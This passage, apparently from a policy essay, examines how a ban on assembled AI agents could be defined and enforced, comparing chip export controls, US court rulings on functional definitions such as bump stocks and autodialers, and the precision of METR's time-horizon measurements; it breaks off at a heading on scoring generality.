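- **Use a standard benchmark.** Results changed with the operating system, and industry representatives expected designers to find ways around any particular test.

A scaffold serves as both the connecting equipment and the software of an assembled agent, so controls on scaffolds would be at least as hard to enforce as export controls on either. Benchmarks have also become a problem again, because the scaffold can change a model's score.

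In 2006, the government largely stopped trying to control ordinary clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only high-precision arithmetic and weights it by processor type. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were common in specialised supercomputers, have a weight of 0.9, while other processors have a weight of 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second), which a vector machine reaches at a raw speed of about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary machine at 2.5 teraflops.

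The bureau set the limit with Chinese clusters in mind, because several already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. It restricted the specialised machines that governments could still control and released the rest.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips to China with a rule that accounted for chips being combined into clusters. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Training a large model takes many chips that constantly share results, so slower connections make a cluster less useful.

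Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, including the 600 gigabytes per second for data exchange. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered them the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100. Engineers could make up for part of the difference with software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using communication software written to hide much of the delay in exchanging data.

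A year later, the department replaced the limit on data exchange with two measures of chip performance. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls apply to any chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if its performance density is at least 5.92.

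The density measure stops designers from simply dividing a forbidden chip into smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a performance of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6. If a designer cuts it into three, each piece has a performance of 1,600, but the density is still 6, so the rule covers all three. Cutting it into four would avoid the rule, because each piece would fall below 1,600, but the buyer would have more chips to connect.

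A comparable rule for AI would be based on a model's ability relative to its size, so it would cover the small, efficient models that are most useful to someone assembling an agent at home. But no one can measure a model's ability as reliably as an inspector can measure a chip's area.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just below the new limits. It had less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, which matters a great deal for running a language model. The limits were written mainly with training in mind, so they still allowed exports of a chip that was good for running agents. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, but that summer it agreed to grant licences.

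The latest change is a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Before the rule, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on, but it excludes qualifying American-owned businesses. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) also describes closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

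After four years, the rules depend on who uses a chip as well as how fast it is. An AI ban would face the same problem with rented models, because a scaffold can query a model on someone else's computer as easily as one on the owner's own.

### Controls that depend on the buyer or the purpose

Export law has long had controls based on an item's use or buyer rather than on a technical limit. Under an end-use control, an ordinary item needs a licence if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for a specified purpose, such as making missiles. An end-user control requires a licence to export such an item to particular buyers.

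The October 2022 rules include an end-use control that closely resembles a ban on assembled agents, because it restricts parts according to the system they will form. The rules define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand teraflops) of high-precision computing power within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a few houses. Anyone who knows that certain parts will go into such a machine in China needs a licence to supply them, even if each part is too slow to need one otherwise.

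An AI law could copy this structure by forbidding anyone to supply a model or scaffold knowing that the customer will build a forbidden agent. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid liability by refusing to ask questions. Such a rule would put pressure on companies that build custom systems for clients, but a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download knows very little about any particular user. Officials can also add up the petaflops in a supercomputer before anyone switches it on, but they can't calculate an agent's autonomy that way.

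Suppliers don't always judge their customers well. The 1996 rules let exporters decide whether a buyer was military. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that in 1997 several computers exported without a licence reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move one group of 16 machines to a commercial computing centre. Congress then required exporters to notify the government before selling fast computers to tier 3 countries, and required officials to inspect the machines after delivery. By January 2002, the officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections, though some of those machines were no longer fast enough to be worth checking.

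The government can also tell a company that a particular product, buyer or use now requires a licence, in what exporters call an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, before the public rules appeared. Such a letter avoids most of the problems of a vague definition, because the recipient knows exactly what it must not do. An AI regulator could use one to stop a company from hosting a model after testers showed that a new scaffold made it dangerous. But the regulator can't send a letter to a hobbyist whose agent it hasn't discovered.

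Export controls also use the phrase "specially designed" to determine which parts are controlled. Since 2013, the US definition has had two stages. The first covers a part, accessory or software made for use in or with a controlled item. The second exempts it if, for example, it is an ordinary fastener, it is equivalent to a part already in production for an uncontrolled product, or its developer always meant it for general use. For some of these exemptions, the exporter needs documents from the time of development as proof.

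This two-stage test would protect general scaffolds such as Codex much better than a parts clause alone. Like the silencer clause in gun law, it could still cover software written for the forbidden purpose. But a hobbyist could build the same agent entirely from released parts. Hobbyists also rarely keep design records, so the documentary rule would either penalize informal work or have to be relaxed.

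### Software defined by what it does

Software has no speed rating, so export officials have had to describe its function. Their rules for encryption, which turns readable data into a code, can cover even a product that has no encryption if customers can add it. For example, a company might sell an email program without encryption and let foreign customers plug in their own. The rules therefore treat an "open cryptographic interface", a mechanism that lets a customer add encryption without the manufacturer's help, as a reason for stricter control.

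Manufacturers could comply by restricting which encryption modules their products accepted. Microsoft, for example, made Windows accept only modules that Microsoft had digitally signed. The definition also excludes general-purpose interfaces that accept any kind of module, because otherwise it would cover a large share of all software.

An AI law could similarly restrict products that let a user connect any model to tools that act without approval. Codex, which has settings for the model and for approval, is one such product. A company could lock a hosted product so that it accepted only approved combinations. The hobbyist's agent is harder to lock, because anyone can remove a signature check from open code. The exclusion for general interfaces would also be hard to copy into an AI law. A language model's interface is very general, since it takes in text and puts out text, and an exclusion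 broad enough to protect ordinary software would probably protect most scaffolds too.

A second attempt to define software by function went badly. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013, it added an entry aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The entry defines "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also either extracts or changes data, or alters a program's normal path so that it runs instructions supplied from outside. The controls apply to the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

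The drafters excluded some harmless products by name, including debuggers and software that tracks lost devices, but they overlooked much of the work of computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and then sends the details to the software's maker. If the maker was in another country, the researcher might have needed an export licence to report the flaw. Security firms also use attack tools to test their customers' defences.

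When the Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, it received nearly 300 comments, many from security researchers and companies, and decided to rewrite it. That year, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technology shared to disclose security flaws or respond to attacks. The revised American rule took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

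The 2013 definition described the technique accurately, but attackers and defenders both use that technique. The precursor rules in the Sanders-Casar bill and the British draft have the same weakness. A system that hacks into computers may be testing them at the owner's request, and a capability definition alone can't distinguish such a test from an attack. The later exemption depends on why people exchange the technology, so it partly returns to a rule about use.

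### China's proposal to control agents

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of them concern AI, and the proposal would prohibit exporting the core technology of agents that serve key information infrastructure, national defence or core government affairs. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* presents the revision as routine management of the technology trade.

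This prohibition is unusual in naming agents explicitly, but it defines them by whom they serve. It could cover an office assistant in a defence ministry and leave out a far more capable agent in a private company. Officials can apply the test without measuring autonomy or generality, but it would not cover a hobbyist's agent, which serves only its owner.

The draft also leaves out the easiest forms of access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of restricted models but not access through programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public, so it probably wouldn't cover three published open-weight models and a published scaffold.

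### From a border to a home

Export controls apply to a limited number of companies that want to keep trading. These companies employ specialists to classify their products and can ask the government for a ruling in advance. A definition that is too broad usually results in paperwork or a lost sale, and officials can correct it with exceptions for friendly countries or civilian buyers. A ban on possessing an agent would apply to everyone in the country, including people who have never heard of the ban, and someone who misunderstood the definition could go to prison.

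Export law also has criminal penalties, including prison sentences of up to 20 years, but only for wilful violations. A domestic ban that required only recklessness, as the Sanders-Casar bill does, would combine an export rule's broad technical wording with a lower standard of guilt.

Officials can also intervene in an export, because the exporter has to find a buyer, ship the goods and often file a declaration. But a hobbyist may already have the model files on disk and can connect them with a scaffold without anyone else taking part. For much the same reason, controls on encryption and model weights are harder to enforce than controls on chips.

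An AI ban would also have to meet a stricter standard than export controls. Goodman and colleagues thought export controls worthwhile if they forced an adversary to spend more time, money and effort on getting the same technology. China's computer clusters got around the speed limit, but the wider policy had not necessarily failed if American laboratories stayed ahead. Supporters of an AI ban want nobody, including hobbyists, to assemble the agent at all, so a rule that only made this slower or more expensive would achieve much less for them.

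## When do courts read functional definitions narrowly?

If a government banned assembled agents, the hardest cases would involve systems that do almost what the ban forbids. American courts have faced similar problems with rifles, chemicals and telephone equipment. In the best-known cases they read the definition narrowly, but they have read other definitions broadly. Their choice seems to depend partly on how many ordinary possessions a broad reading would cover.

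### A rifle that fires as fast as a machine gun

The National Firearms Act defines a machine gun by how it fires. The definition covers a weapon that shoots, or "can be readily restored to shoot", more than one shot "automatically", without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". It doesn't cover an ordinary semiautomatic rifle, because the shooter has to work the trigger again for each shot.

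A bump stock is a plastic casing that replaces the part of a rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest of the rifle slide back and forth inside it. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still on a ledge and pushes the front of the rifle forward with the other hand. When the rifle fires, the recoil throws it backward, and the trigger moves away from the finger and resets. The forward push then brings the trigger back against the finger, and the rifle fires again. It can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute this way, compared with 700 to 950 for a military M16 and about 60 for an ordinary person with a semiautomatic rifle.

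ATF had concluded more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017 a gunman who used them killed 58 people at a music festival in Las Vegas. The agency then reversed its position, and its 2018 rule ordered owners to destroy the devices or hand them in. The Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024).

Writing for the majority, Justice Thomas took "function of the trigger" to mean the trigger's own movement, and the trigger on a rifle with a bump stock still has to reset before every shot. He also held that such a rifle doesn't fire "automatically", because the shooter must keep just the right pressure on the front grip. ATF objected that this reading made the ban easy to evade. Thomas replied that a law can be narrower than its purpose might suggest without being useless, and that Congress could have defined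 machine guns by their rate of fire.

Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, read "function of the trigger" as the act by which the shooter starts the firing. The president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934, had treated it as equivalent to a single pull. She also pointed out that an M16 in automatic mode needs continuous pressure too, on the trigger instead of the grip. Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority but conceded that the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no material difference between the two weapons. So judges can agree that a device is as dangerous as the banned one and still hold that the ban doesn't cover it.

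### A "chemical weapon" that burned a thumb

The machine-gun definition is precise, but the Supreme Court also read a very broad definition narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had fathered her closest friend's child. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread two toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to cause a rash. The friend suffered one minor burn, on a thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The statute covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless the person has it for a peaceful purpose.

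All nine justices voted to reverse the conviction. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that no ordinary speaker would say Bond had used a chemical weapon. On the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the family goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing one. Because states already prosecute assaults, Roberts wouldn't assume that Congress meant to take over that work unless it said so clearly.

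Justice Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond, and voted to reverse only because he believed Congress had no power to punish such a local crime. He argued that courts must follow a statute's own definition even when it departs from ordinary usage. ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* quotes his complaint that the majority treated a law's breadth as ambiguity. Scalia also warned that the ruling left people unable to tell which chemicals, in which circumstances, would make them felons. A court that narrows a broad definition to protect harmless conduct can make the definition less clear.

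*Bond* may be a weak precedent. Roberts called the case exceptional and relied heavily on the division of power between the federal government and the states. In *Cargill*, the majority quoted a more recent ruling under which courts must treat statutory definitions as "virtually conclusive", a standard much closer to Scalia's view.

### What is a phone capable of?

The closest precedent for a conversion clause comes from robocall law. In 1991, Congress restricted the use of autodialers to call mobile phones without consent. It defined an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" to produce or store phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 to $1,500 per call.

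In 2015, the Federal Communications Commission decided that "capacity" included what equipment could do after someone changed its software, because it wanted to stop telemarketers from circumventing the law. The possibility had to be more than theoretical, so a rotary-dial phone didn't count.

A trade association for debt collectors and several companies challenged the decision, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with them on this point in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018). Nobody disputed that adding an app could turn almost any smartphone into an autodialer. Under the FCC's reading, someone who got a new acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and texted them a party invitation could be breaking federal law without ever having installed such an app. Congress had been concerned about hundreds of thousands of telemarketers, but the FCC's definition could apply to hundreds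 of millions of people.

The court thought the meaning of "capacity" should depend on how much work it would take to add the function to a device, from flipping a switch to rebuilding the equipment, and on how much equipment the definition would then cover. It did not limit the term to what a device can do at the moment. Installing an app is close to flipping a switch, so ease of modification alone would have favoured the FCC, but the FCC lost because its reading covered too many phones.

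Three years later, the Supreme Court narrowed the definition further in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had received texts warning him that someone had tried to log in to his Facebook account, although he had never had one. Facebook's system texted stored numbers automatically but didn't generate numbers at random or in sequence. Duguid argued that the phrase about a number generator applied only to equipment that "produces" numbers, not equipment that "stores" them. The Court unanimously disagreed, mainly for grammatical reasons.

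Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, explains that the Court also feared Duguid's reading could make mobile phone owners liable for speed dialling, since virtually all modern mobile phones can store and dial numbers. But the narrow reading excludes the technology that telemarketers now mostly use, which dials lists of targeted customers. Those calls are covered only if they use an artificial or recorded voice. The Court knew that number generators were becoming obsolete but held that updating the law was up to Congress. In July 2022, a bill intended as a possible response went to a House committee, according to McDermott's *Multiple Layers of TCPA Defense Remain Important after Duguid*.

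### When do separate devices make one system?

One of the autodialer rulings also dealt with equipment assembled from separate parts. Navient, a student loan servicer, called a borrower's mother and brother after he fell behind on his payments. Its equipment combined dialling software from one company with a database server that ran Microsoft software. The dialling software couldn't run a calling campaign without a database server, but the trial judge treated the server as separate and ruled for Navient.

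The Third Circuit, in *Panzarella v. Navient Solutions, Inc.* (2022), held that this was a mistake. The court reasoned that "equipment" can mean several objects that serve one purpose, and that by using the word "system," Congress showed it meant to cover devices that work together. It didn't matter that different companies had made the parts or that the server had its own hardware. The court also cited an FCC ruling, which the D.C. Circuit had left in place, that devices can form one autodialer even if separate companies own them.

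Navient still won because the judges read the prohibition more narrowly than the definition. Congress had banned making calls "using" an autodialer, which the judges took to mean using its ability to generate numbers. Navient had dialled numbers from its own records. The judges imagined a machine that could switch between dialling random numbers and dialling existing customers. It would always be an autodialer, but only its calls to random numbers would break the law.

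In 1991, a witness told Congress that telemarketers could cheaply turn ordinary computers into autodialers. A broad definition prevents companies from escaping the law at the outset by arguing about how their machines work, while a narrow prohibition protects people who use the same machines harmlessly. But this approach requires a ban on use, so it doesn't help someone whose offence is possession.

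### Ambiguity, notice and knowledge

The rule of lenity is one of several doctrines that make narrow readings more likely in criminal cases. It decided *Thompson/Center*, but judges disagree about how much ambiguity it requires. In *Wooden v. United States* (2022), Justice Kavanaugh wrote that lenity should rarely if ever decide a case, because it applies only if a statute is still grievously ambiguous after a court has tried every other method of interpretation. Justice Gorsuch would apply it whenever a reasonable doubt remains. In the bump-stock case, the Fifth Circuit relied on lenity, but the Supreme Court didn't need it because it found the text clear.

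A court can refuse to enforce a criminal law at all if the law is unconstitutionally vague, meaning that it is too unclear to give people fair notice or gives police and prosecutors too much discretion. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. The clause required judges to imagine the typical version of the crime instead of examining what the person had done. The Court said it did not generally object to laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to real conduct.

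The knowledge requirement can protect a defendant even when the definition plainly covers the object. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found an AR-15 rifle containing several M16 parts. Someone had filed away a metal stop that prevents automatic fire. Harold Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it and that he didn't know it could. The trial judge told the jury that the government didn't have to prove he knew, and he was convicted of possessing an unregistered machine gun, an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun.

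The Court's reasoning depended on how common guns are. Someone who owns a hand grenade should expect strict regulation, but millions of Americans lawfully own rifles, and the Court doubted that Congress wanted to imprison people who had no reason to think their rifles were different. The same argument would help someone with an ordinary open-weight model. But in *Staples*, the Court was interpreting a statute that didn't mention knowledge. If Congress clearly chose recklessness, as in the Sanders-Casar bill, courts would generally apply that lower standard.

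Agencies also have less power to settle unclear wording than they used to. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency's reasoning can still persuade them. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Court applied a similar principle to the robocall law, holding that trial courts in private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's interpretation.

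*Loper Bright* probably didn't cause the narrow readings above. The FCC lost in *ACA International* while *Chevron* was still in force, and Faegre Drinker (2024) notes that the Court decided *Cargill* without addressing deference. The Court had also said in 2014 that the government's reading of a criminal statute deserves no deference. But *Loper Bright* allows Congress to expressly authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details, and a drafter could use that option.

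### Fishing reels and tiny antennas

Courts have also applied functional definitions to improvised devices. In *United States v. Camp* (2003), a gun owner had put a motorised fishing reel inside a rifle's trigger guard and added a switch that made the reel turn and work the original trigger repeatedly. The Fifth Circuit held that the result was a machine gun. In 2009, another appeals court upheld ATF's decision that the Akins Accelerator, a bump stock that used a spring instead of the shooter's hand to push the rifle forward, was also a machine gun.

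The majority in *Cargill* did not rule on bump stocks with springs, and Michael Cargill, who brought the case, did not challenge the classification of motorised devices as machine guns. Classifying either device as a machine gun is easier to reconcile with the requirement that a weapon fire "automatically", because a spring or motor supplies the continuing effort. It is harder to decide whether the trigger functions only once, and Sotomayor predicted disputes about "forced reset triggers", which push the trigger forward after each shot while the shooter keeps pulling. In May 2025, the Justice Department settled its litigation with a leading maker of these triggers and agreed to let it sell them for rifles.

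The Supreme Court read a functional definition broadly in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet. Copyright law requires permission to perform a programme publicly, so Aereo assigned each viewer a separate antenna and a separate copy of the programme, and argued that each transmission was therefore private. Six justices ruled against it because the service closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had changed the law to cover in 1976. Scalia objected that resemblance was too uncertain a test and that closing loopholes was Congress's job. Lenity did not help Aereo because the case was civil.

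### Hacking tools in Germany

Courts outside the United States have dealt with similar definitions. In 2007, Germany made it a crime to prepare for computer intrusion by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit that offence. Computer security professionals feared that the law covered their tools, as researchers later did when the Wassenaar countries restricted intrusion software. The head of a security company and a university teacher were among those who filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court.

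In May 2009, a panel of the court dismissed the complaints because the law, correctly read, didn't put the complainants at risk. The law covers a program only if its developer created or changed it with criminal use in mind and there is outward evidence of that intention, for example in the program's design or advertising. It isn't enough that someone could use the program for a crime. A security tester who obtained genuine malicious software to test a client's network would also lack the intent to prepare a crime.

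The ruling removed much of the uncertainty without striking down the law. But a test based on the developer's criminal purpose would exempt nearly every AI scaffold, including one that produced a dangerous agent by accident.

### What separates the narrow readings from the broad ones?

| Case | Object | Reading | What a broad reading might also cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cargill* | Bump stock | Narrow | Ordinary semiautomatic rifles |
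| *Bond* | Irritating chemicals | Narrow | Detergent and vinegar |
| *ACA International* | Phone that could run an autodialing app | Narrow | Nearly every smartphone |
| *Duguid* | System that texts stored numbers | Narrow | Nearly every mobile phone |
| German ruling | Security software | Narrow | Tools that network administrators use |
| *Camp* | Rifle with a motorised reel | Broad | Very little |
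| *Aereo* | One antenna per viewer | Broad | Some online storage services |

Courts seem most reluctant to adopt a reading that would make large numbers of ordinary people lawbreakers. The bump-stock case partly fits this pattern, because Thomas pointed out that a skilled shooter can bump fire a semiautomatic rifle without any accessory, so ATF's reasoning would have classified ordinary rifles as machine guns. In *Aereo*, the majority expressly declined to decide how its ruling applied to online storage. *VanDerStok* also fits, because the pistol kits had no obvious use except to become pistols.

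The machine-gun definition describes a mechanism, so an inventor could achieve nearly the same result with a different one. The robocall definition has the same weakness because it depends on a particular way of choosing numbers. A definition based on results is harder to design around, but it is more likely to cover harmless things, which gives judges a reason to narrow it.

These few cases can't establish a firm rule. The Supreme Court might have decided *Duguid* the same way on grammar alone, and it might have ruled differently in *Bond* if the prosecution had involved a local matter that states couldn't handle themselves.

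### Applying the cases to "can easily be modified to exhibit"

The conversion clause in the Sanders-Casar summary is harder to read narrowly than the definition in *ACA International* because it mentions modification explicitly. The FCC had to read future modifications into the word "capacity". Under the conversion clause, a court couldn't simply hold that only present performance counts, so the dispute would be about what "easily" and "modified" mean.

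The clause would almost certainly cover a finished agent that needed only its approval prompts turned off, because that is like flipping a switch. Adding a scaffold to a model is more like installing an app on a phone. It may take only minutes, but a court that worried about a definition covering "nearly every smartphone" might also worry about one covering every copy of a popular model. Three separate models on a disk would be a harder case for the prosecution. It could cite *Panzarella* to argue that the models form one system once the hobbyist connects them, but Navient's devices were already working together.

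The comparison with phones is imperfect, because far fewer people keep an open-weight model at home than carry a smartphone. If only a few strong models could pass the performance test in a good scaffold, a broad reading would affect few ordinary users. As models improved, a broad reading would affect more of them, and the case for a narrow one would get stronger. Courts could therefore end up applying the clause to fewer systems just as agents became easier to assemble.

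The defence could also argue from the word "superintelligence". The hobbyist's agent matches human experts at office work, which satisfies the summary's definition but falls short of what most people mean by the word. Under *Bond*, that mismatch might justify a narrower reading. The prosecution would reply that Congress had written its own definition, and after *Cargill* that is probably the stronger argument. *Bond*'s concern about federal intrusion would also carry less weight, because states have no long tradition of prosecuting people for assembling agents.

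A demonstration could answer part of the vagueness objection. If an examiner installed a common scaffold and the system then performed at the forbidden level, the jury would be judging a real modification, as ATF's 21-minute pistol test allowed the Court to do in *VanDerStok*. But the examiner might use skills the hobbyist lacks, or a scaffold published after the arrest. A fair test would have to use software available at the time of the alleged offence. The prosecution would also have to show that the hobbyist knew such a change would work, or recklessly disregarded the risk that it would.

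Congress could reduce these disputes by directing the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence to define "easily" in terms of time, skill and software. After *Loper Bright*, the statute would have to give the department that authority, and courts would still check whether its rules stayed within the statute's limits. Until the department issued those rules, each judge would have to decide what counts as "easily".

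The bump-stock case also suggests how someone might design around a ban on autonomy. Suppose the hobbyist's agent pauses every few hundred steps until a person presses a key. If the law prohibited only agents that act "automatically", the hobbyist could compare the key press to pressure on the rifle's front grip. ControlAI's British draft largely closes this gap, because a system can have a skill "independently" even when a human is nominally involved. Pressing a key without looking at the agent's work would hardly count as meaningful control.

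## Can autonomy and generality be measured well enough to convict someone?

A prosecutor would have to prove how autonomous, general and capable the agent was to convict the hobbyist under a ban on agents that are highly all three. A statute might measure the length of tasks the agent can finish unaided, the range of work it can do, or the freedom its operator gives it. An agent can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

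### How long a task can the agent finish?

The best-known measure of unaided work is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, defines it as the time a person takes to do tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, and software marks each run as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

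p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β determines how quickly p falls as t increases.

METR estimated h at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.58. The formula predicts that Opus 4.5 will succeed on 53% of four-hour tasks, and that an agent with the same β and a horizon of three and a half hours would succeed on 48%. A legal limit of four hours would therefore ban Opus 4.5 and allow the other agent because of a difference of five percentage points.

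A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours, not to how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the hobbyist's agent might run for days and still have a horizon of 20 minutes.

Horizons have grown quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update that adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment.

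### How precise are the estimates?

Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test has few very long tasks, and that researchers have often had to guess how long those would take a person. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) was using in January took eight hours or more.

In March, METR (2026) concluded that the choice of tasks was the largest source of error. When it left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. An eight-hour legal limit would therefore ban or allow the model depending on whether those tasks were included. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap just reflects how much a few tasks can change the result.

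The same analysis showed that an agent can perform strictly better and get a lower score, which a defence lawyer could use to challenge the test. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

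The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If nobody has completed a task and a researcher estimates its length instead, the range is a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The measure is therefore much better for following progress over several years than for placing one agent above or below a threshold.

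Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legal limit of ten minutes would prohibit some agents and allow others of almost identical ability.

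A legislature might prefer to ban only highly reliable agents, since an agent that fails half the time is a poor replacement for an expert. But high reliability would be even harder to prove. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### Does a good test score carry over to real work?

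METR's main tasks are mostly programming with clear right answers, so they are weak evidence about the office work that the hobbyist's agent does. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers more kinds of work. It uses paid freelance projects from fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. An agent passes a project if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

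Of the existing tests, this one probably comes closest to the ban's idea of expert work across many fields. But the score is an average, so two agents could each pass 40% of the projects without passing any of the same ones. A court would need the results for each field and a rule for how many fields are enough.

Models look less capable in other tests of real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met its standard for employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were "clearly below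 the bar" at this a year ago, but newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar".

One company's descriptions of its own agents can support opposite arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A prosecutor would quote that announcement. The defence would quote the results OpenAI reported two months later, described in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running trained models. Both accounts can be true, because the September announcement concerned work under human direction.

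In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated the gap between the time horizons implied by benchmark scores and those that companies found in their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores on Epoch's index into hours rather than using direct measurements, and critics have objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. The true ratio could therefore be much smaller, though even a ratio of five would change many verdicts.

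### Can anyone score generality?

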